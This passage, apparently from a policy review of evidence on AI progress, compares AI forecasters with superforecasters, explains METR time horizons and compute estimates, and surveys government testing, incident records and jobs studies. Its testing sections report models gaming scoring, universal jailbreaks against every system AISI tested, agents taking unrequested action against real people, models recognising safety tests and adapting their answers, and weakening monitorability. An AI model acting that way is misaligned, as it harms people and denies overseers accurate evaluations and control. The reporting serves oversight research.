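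However, the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. Economists who assume the same capabilities in 2030 may still expect very different AI in the 2040s, and that difference would probably show up in the study as disagreement about economic effects. The study still suggests that a perfect forecast of AI capabilities in 2030 would leave much of the argument about jobs and growth unsettled. A labour ministry might learn more from data on how companies already use AI than from such a forecast.

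People who agree on forecasts can still disagree on policy. About 72% of the economists supported retraining workers for AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, while the public favoured all three.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's first report misstated one of its most prominent findings. Panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented their average answer, 23%, as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and the full report made the same error.

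A reader pointed out in the comments that a forecast vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might think the candidate has an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening. They expect 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The panellist would then answer 23% (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%), even though they put the probability of rapid progress at 10%.

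A blogger called titotal agreed with the criticism, raised it with the Institute and published a detailed explanation. By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report and the post, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The Institute defended its choice of question by arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, unlike a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid".

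The new wording is accurate, but it can't show how panellists understood the question. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, since even the Institute's staff had described it wrongly. The error affected one of 18 questions. Researchers had already dropped another, about AI in schools, because panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways.

The same reader objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes, and that someone who expected AI to stall had to choose it too. The Institute replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. It agreed to make this clear when reporting the results.

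A summary can also mislead when its numbers are right. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The Institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early win partly because they thought the test favoured machines. The full report explained this, but the post noted only that people disagreed about what such a win would mean. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down an AI win, but the omitted explanation matters because it shows that the early date partly reflects superforecasters' views of the test.

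### Who answers

Most experts whom researchers approach don't take part. The panel's lists contained about 4,000 experts, and 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Participation was 11% among policy specialists and 3.5% in industry. For the economic study, researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the study's list of well-known economists.

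People who expect AI to change the world quickly could object that few of those who share their view are answering. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the people first invited to the panel but only 8% of respondents. Some of those who do take part skip questions because they have inside information, so the people who know most about unreleased models may not answer the questions where they would help most.

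Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the company employees who did respond, which barely changed the results. They also found few differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed statistically significant differences, not far above the roughly 20 expected by chance. Both findings weaken the objection, but weighting works only if the employees who answered think like those who didn't, and real differences are hard to detect between small groups.

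Another imbalance may have pushed the results the other way. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Giving their answers less weight didn't change the overall results much either.

Weighting also can't determine whom to invite. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though their definition excludes physical work, whereas half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The AI Digest group chose to take part in a forecasting survey, so it doesn't represent the field either. An official who consulted only one group could wrongly conclude that experts broadly agree on when AGI will arrive.

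## Live contests between AI forecasters and people

The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028. In July 2026, the best AI systems were already about as accurate as superforecasters on that benchmark. The evidence comes from live contests, where people and programs forecast events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Most of these events are only weeks or months away, and hardly any questions are about what a new policy would change.

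### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

The benchmark is called ForecastBench, and the highest-ranked AI system on its main leaderboard in July came from Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how the system works. For example, another contest asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March 2026. A system like Cassi's would first split this into smaller questions, such as whether the company had hired banks and how long firms usually take to file after doing so. It would write search queries for each one, collect recent articles, and discard any that were out of date or irrelevant. Several language models would then each produce a forecast with reasons. Finally, another model would review the reasoning and settle on one probability. Unlike simple averaging, this step can exclude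 an estimate based on a misread date.

Much simpler programs used to do nearly as well. Metaculus enters its own bots in its contests, using the same prompt of about 30 lines with different language models. Each bot searches the news, makes five forecasts and combines them. One of these bots won the contest in early 2025, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, according to Metaculus. The choice of search provider made no clear difference, but in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version of a model that reasoned for longer scored better. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots, so a small government team could probably build a good one.

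Programs can also do research that few people would have time for. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He works with Preseen, the company that built it, but he also says that AI forecasters can't read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes get the rules of probability wrong. A year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

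### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench in rounds of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data such as share prices, interest rates and conflict records. The other half are market questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Entrants can see the market's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

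The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. On a market question, it subtracts the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. In independent calculations published in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions that had resolved, compared with 0.100 for the market, so their adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, was −0.022, which ranked it higher because lower scores are better.

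New entrants appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings are unstable. A preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by mid-April. But 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard by July.

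The institute's claim of parity in July is based on the main leaderboard, where the superforecasters still ranked first overall but their lead over several AI systems was not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would put it at least that far behind 41% of the time. These p-values don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because they could also result from a real gap that the data are too sparse to reveal, and half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from only 57 market questions.

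Cassi's system was the first named AI entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement, because forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up how often something has happened before. The institute planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published the results by early December.

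### Metaculus's contests

Metaculus compares bots with people who are forecasting at the same time. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a programme that includes bot tournaments, with $175,000 in prizes a year, and a comparison with professional forecasters. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their past accuracy and clear explanations of their forecasts.

In spring 2026 ten professionals answered a random third of the bots' 297 questions. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots using only questions the professionals weren't given, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

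A team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to what happened and q is the probability the other team gave. If the bots said 60%, the professionals said 75% and the event happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. The last column of the table converts each season's average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for what happened, as a share of the professionals' |
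|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was far too large to be luck (Metaculus gives a p-value of 0.00001). The lead in summer 2026 was tiny. Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. But that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The bots could be six points better or worse than the professionals, and a six-point gap would be more than half the size of the 2024 gap.

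Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. This may be partly because the professionals could read and draw on one another's comments. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, presumably because most of them were much weaker than the top ten.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, with about fifty questions a season. Mantic's bot came fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027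 (Metaculus, 2026).

Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were there again, and one of Preseen's bots was 40th. FutureEval is the better evidence because it compares teams rather than individuals and uses separate questions to pick the bot team.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the July claim within days. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise mostly worked alone, under time pressure, and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment says about eight of them answered each question on average, whereas even its most basic projects use 16 or more, who can discuss the question and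 revise their answers. AI developers have also had two years to study where the dataset questions come from.

These criticisms are fair, and the institute itself had warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. But FutureEval avoids most of these problems because its professionals forecast alongside the bots and share their reasoning. In July, Good Judgment cited FutureEval to support its own case, since the professionals had won every contest until then by a large margin. Less than six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring contest, a margin that could easily have been due to chance.

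Another objection is that AI systems may just be copying the market. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus tested how much entrants' forecasts improve on the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as doing worse than the price entrants were shown, but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days more recent. When compared with the price entrants saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

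Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' came closest to beating the market. Both did better than the market when tested on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. So the finding is a serious problem for most of the leaderboard, but not for the claim that Cassi matches the superforecasters, who could also see the market price. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

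The finding matters more for governments, because most policy questions have no market to copy. The institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so on average the models did slightly worse than the price they were given. These models have no search tools. Without a price, a system like Cassi's would surely do better than they did, but its leaderboard score doesn't show how much better.

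Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The cut came, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of only 0.006, so this one success is very weak evidence. A 100% forecast is also reckless if the forecaster can be wrong even occasionally.

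The Financial Times test was a backtest, in which the system forecast events that had already happened. Backtests are quick, but a model may have learned the outcome in training, and a search for old articles can return one updated after the event. The newspaper used models whose training ended before the events, which deals with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

A small leak can decide a close result in a backtest. In a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. If leaked articles had let the system answer 3% of the questions perfectly, that would account for its whole lead. ForecastBench and FutureEval don't have this problem because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. A government choosing a forecasting service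 should therefore give much more weight to results like theirs than to a vendor's backtest.

The profits some people made with AI forecasters in 2026 are also live evidence of how well these systems perform. Astral Codex Ten described a meeting with the founder of a start-up whose system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such profits reflect speed as well as accuracy, since a program can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts. The founders who talk about their returns are also likely to be the ones who did well.

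Nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters are clearly better than the best human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that extinction forecasts are useful to governments, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. The 2026 results are consistent with that prediction, but also with AI being on course to overtake human forecasters. Another year or two of contests should show which is right.

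### From contest questions to policy questions

Contest entrants answer questions that somebody else has written, but an official has to write the question first. Good Judgment found in trials that language models did this poorly. Their questions relied on data that nobody collects, had ambiguous resolution criteria, and lacked the political context that would make them useful. ForecastBench also includes only yes-or-no questions, although a ministry planning a retraining budget would want a range for the number of job losses. The institute planned to add questions of that kind in autumn 2026.

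In about 2025, the institute also tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, which are closer to what officials want to know. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The experts Alexander interviewed in late 2026 thought the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average intelligent person. The institute expects to have a better measure in early 2027.

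FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, and FutureSearch added explicitly causal ones after seeing a draft of the Astral Codex Ten article. Nobody has published a study of how well the causal forecasts work. The institute's *Freeciv* experiments could provide a first test. If an AI forecaster predicted that building a wall would raise a city's chance of survival from 50% to 70%, the researchers could check both figures by replaying the game with and without the wall.

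Questions about AI itself are another weak spot. Todd reckons that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most, so an AI system that matches superforecasters may underestimate it too. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots may make this worse, since it states that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

The Astral Codex Ten writer asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. The writer, who belongs to a movement that is putting a great deal of money into getting such a treaty, decided that the question was probably too unusual for the systems to handle. He may well be right, as nobody has tested them on questions like this. But he also admits that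 he rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views, and he worries in the same article that other people will do this. A minister with a policy to defend would find it at least as easy to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

Officials are more likely to accept a surprising forecast if they can check the reasons for it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes experts' probabilities next to those of three AI forecasters, with the AI systems' written reasoning. Readers can check whether a cited event happened or whether a historical rate is right. The reasoning can also expose a weakness, as it did when it showed that the Financial Times system relied on market trackers. However, a model can write a persuasive explanation for a bad forecast, and when the final probability combines several models' forecasts, the written reasoning may not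 fully explain it.

Confidentiality is harder to solve. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring bot tournament, uses AskNews, Perplexity and OpenAI, among other services. If a trade ministry used it to ask how China would respond to an unannounced export ban, several companies would receive the question. The ministry could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, but the forecaster would still need current news. In one live test of AIA Forecaster, turning off its search made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. The ministry could download news in bulk and search it privately. It could also disguise the question, but the answer may then be less useful.

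The clearest advantage of AI forecasters over people is cost. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Preseen's forecast was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. Hiring a team of superforecasters for the same job would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. At $8 a forecast, a regulator could test forty variants of a draft rule for $320. A causal forecast with ten yes-or-no conditions, which has 1,024 branches, would cost about $8,200. Most of the effort would go into checking the results. An official who spent ten minutes on the reasoning behind each branch would need more than four working weeks.

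## Measurements of AI systems and records of incidents

Most forecasts of AI progress start from measurements of what current systems can do. Officials can also use these measurements directly, without waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. But someone has to choose what to measure, and most disputes about the results are over how far they apply beyond what was measured.

### What a benchmark score means

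A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, so a model that completes 400 of 500 software repairs scores 80%. If the repairs are a random sample of a larger pool, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so another model scoring 81% may be no better. If both models had the same tools and time, an official can infer from a larger gap that one is better at this kind of task, but can't infer from the scores that either could do a software engineer's job.

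Nearly solved benchmarks can't measure much further improvement. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, had reached 94%, so even a far better model could add only six points. Leaked questions can also inflate scores. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68%, and readers can't tell from the score that questions leaked. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that get new questions every month, tests that software generates anew for each run, and question sets kept under strict access controls. Keeping questions secret makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions for mistakes.

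### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the non-profit evaluator, turns benchmark results into a number that is easier to picture. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It then runs the AI model six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

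p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 0.86, a model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people two hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work unattended for ten hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

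METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If the trend continued from 40 hours, the horizon would pass three working weeks in about six months, close to the multi-week software projects that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger for reviewing plans. But their trigger requires AI to complete whole projects on its own, which is harder than succeeding half the time on tidy test tasks.

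The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's older task set had only 31 long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of them; the other times were estimates. When a model solves nearly everything in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

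Analysis choices also matter more as models near the top of the scale. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in fitting the curve, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis. This makes sense because if every human time were twice METR's estimate, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, which could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

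Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in the horizon could be partly due to models passing through the range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

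### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR says the times it reports for humans to complete them are closest to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who knew the project would be faster. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks. In November it added tasks that depend on judgement, including one in which models designed AI tests for METR's own research. Staff rated the best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", but none of the designs was good enough to use.

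OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on work that its researchers assign them. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, the 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of around two or three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

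The investor Ramez Naam found an even larger gap at 80% reliability. In Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives those company figures as an adjusted 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. Naam's comparison is weaker than it looks, because he had no METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from their scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Real assignments also include some that nobody could finish. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will look very short. Even so, it would be a mistake for an official to treat a working week on METR's chart as a week of ordinary office work.

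Outsiders have even more difficulty establishing how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence and publish its main conclusions about risk. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose these redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. A legislator deciding whether to limit the use of AI to build better AI would have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

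### Computing power and cost

Epoch AI, the research group that helped analyse the AI Digest forecasts, estimates how much computing power companies use to train their models. Companies rarely publish the figure, so Epoch often works it out from their hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

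These estimates are rough, but good enough for some legal questions. California's law on the most advanced AI covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. The model in the example would be over both thresholds even if the estimate were three times too high. The amount of computing power used to train a model doesn't show whether it is dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less.

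The falling cost of using AI has the same effect. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. An official thinking of blocking a model because of something only wealthy users can afford to do with it should expect many more people to be able to afford it soon. The rate varies a great deal between tasks, however, and was much faster than average in Epoch's own example, a test of PhD-level science questions. The cost of getting 75% right on that test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

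### Government testing

Government testers can examine models before the public can use them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI tests what the systems can do in fields such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and how easily people can get round their safeguards. In one comparison, its testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way past a model's safety rules) for one generation of models and several hours for the next. The UK government calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. A few hours is still a small obstacle to a determined attacker, and AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

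The UK government says the report is meant to inform decision-makers and makes no policy recommendations. Its clearest users are the developers. According to the government's factsheet, they work with AISI to strengthen safeguards in response to its findings. A test can therefore lead a company to change a model without a decision by a minister.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, does similar work under voluntary agreements with developers, though its best-known public results concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, so independent replication would be useful. If a company can end its cooperation at will, CAISI also has to worry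 about keeping its access.

Testing can cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not involve. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that most testing resumed around the start of October. During the pause, the government had less up-to-date information about the most dangerous cyber abilities. AISI has since tightened internet access and now monitors tests as they run, but the tighter limits may make the tests less like a real attack.

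### Models that suspect a test

Less realistic tests are also easier for a model to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that a model which notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

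The 96% figure doesn't show that the model's suspicion changed its behavior. Even if it did, a model that was equally suspicious in ordinary use might behave the same way there. Test results can mislead when suspicion changes behavior and is more common in evaluations than in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks, testers will see violations in 0.08% of cases and users in 1.8%, more than 20 times as often.

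Testers can make the simulated tools and data more realistic, and they can also watch models in real use, as OpenAI does with the models its own staff use. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. But monitoring is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

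### Incident records

Some public records of AI incidents rely largely on the press. Anyone can submit a report to one of them, the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to add it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to pick out incidents from news articles for its monitor. California and the EU require certain companies to report incidents. California does so under a law passed in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047, and the EU does so under its AI Act.

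| Record | What counts | Who reports | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Anyone, usually from press reports | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm, with potential harm recorded as a "hazard" | Nobody; software searches the news | Everyone |
| California | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some deception of the developer | Developers of the largest models; the public may also report | State officials, with anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
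| EU, for the largest general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The public databases have broad definitions but include only incidents that journalists notice. They contain many deepfakes and chatbot errors, which happen in public, but few failures inside companies. A rise in their counts may reflect only more reporting, and even accurate counts would need to be adjusted for the use of AI, which has also grown quickly.

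Legal reporting duties cover events that companies would prefer to keep quiet, but California defines a reportable incident narrowly. It generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. AISI's incident in August would probably not have qualified, because a government tester rather than a developer was running the agents and AISI has not reported any injuries. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which METR investigated, might not have qualified either unless the deception clause applied. The EU's definition is broader but still excludes near misses with no serious consequences.

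Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. These deadlines help officials respond to emergencies, but the public will learn less from the reports. California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. For now, outsiders know about the serious incidents of 2026 largely through voluntary disclosures by companies and testers, and through investigations like METR's.

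A company also has to notice an incident before it can report one. If monitors become worse at catching misbehaviour, as AISI's December findings suggest they might, reported incidents could fall while actual incidents rise. Officials could check for this by asking companies to report, along with incidents, how often their monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

### Three studies of jobs

Employment data are far better than incident data, because governments and payroll companies routinely count workers. Yet studies from three countries in 2026 gave different impressions of whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

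In August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. In a study reported in November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

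The results differ partly because the Stanford figure measures the number of people in work, while the French and Canadian findings on young people measure hiring. If a group of employers has 1,000 young staff, of whom 300 leave and are normally replaced each year, a 20% fall in hiring, to 240, would reduce headcount by only 6% in the first year. A sharp drop in hiring can therefore be hard to see in the number employed, particularly when the headcount covers workers of all ages. French employers may also have switched from permanent to temporary contracts, which would reduce permanent hiring without reducing employment.

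The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If employment fell by 5% in the exposed group and grew by 17% in the comparison group, the gap would be about 19%. The Stanford economists say in their title that there has been no widespread displacement. In their earlier paper, from 2025, they used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers within the same firms. This helps rule out the possibility that exposed jobs happened to be in struggling companies.

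The Canadian result shows why the comparison group matters. If youth hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 18% in the rest, a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs might attribute the whole fall to AI, although most of it probably had another cause, such as a weak economy. AI could still have had a small effect, or a larger one in a few occupations. The three studies cover different countries, so all of them could be right.

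None of these designs establishes what caused the changes. Researchers usually judge exposure by what AI could do in an occupation, which may differ greatly from how employers have used it. Records of when each firm adopted AI, and for which tasks, would help, though firms that adopt early may differ from the rest in other ways. The retraining payments in the Senate Democrats' draft bill depend on attributing individual job losses to AI. Economists with records of millions of workers have not yet managed to attribute job losses to AI even for a whole age group.

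## Expert reviews of the evidence on AI

The American, French and Canadian studies of young workers gave officials three different impressions. The usual remedy is to ask experts to review all the research on a question. Two international groups now do this regularly for AI. One grew out of a 2023 summit on AI safety, and the United Nations set up the other in 2025. Many governments have welcomed their work, but decisions that changed because of it are much harder to find.

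### How a systematic review works

The strictest kind of review is the systematic review, developed largely in medicine. Reviewers set their methods before they see the results, which makes it harder to pick studies that suit them. They start with a precise question, such as whether an AI assistant helps professional programmers finish tasks faster. They search several databases using a written list of terms. Two people separately check each paper against rules for what to include, perhaps only randomised trials with at least 50 programmers. The reviewers grade each study for weaknesses, such as slow programmers dropping out, and combine the results if the studies are similar enough.

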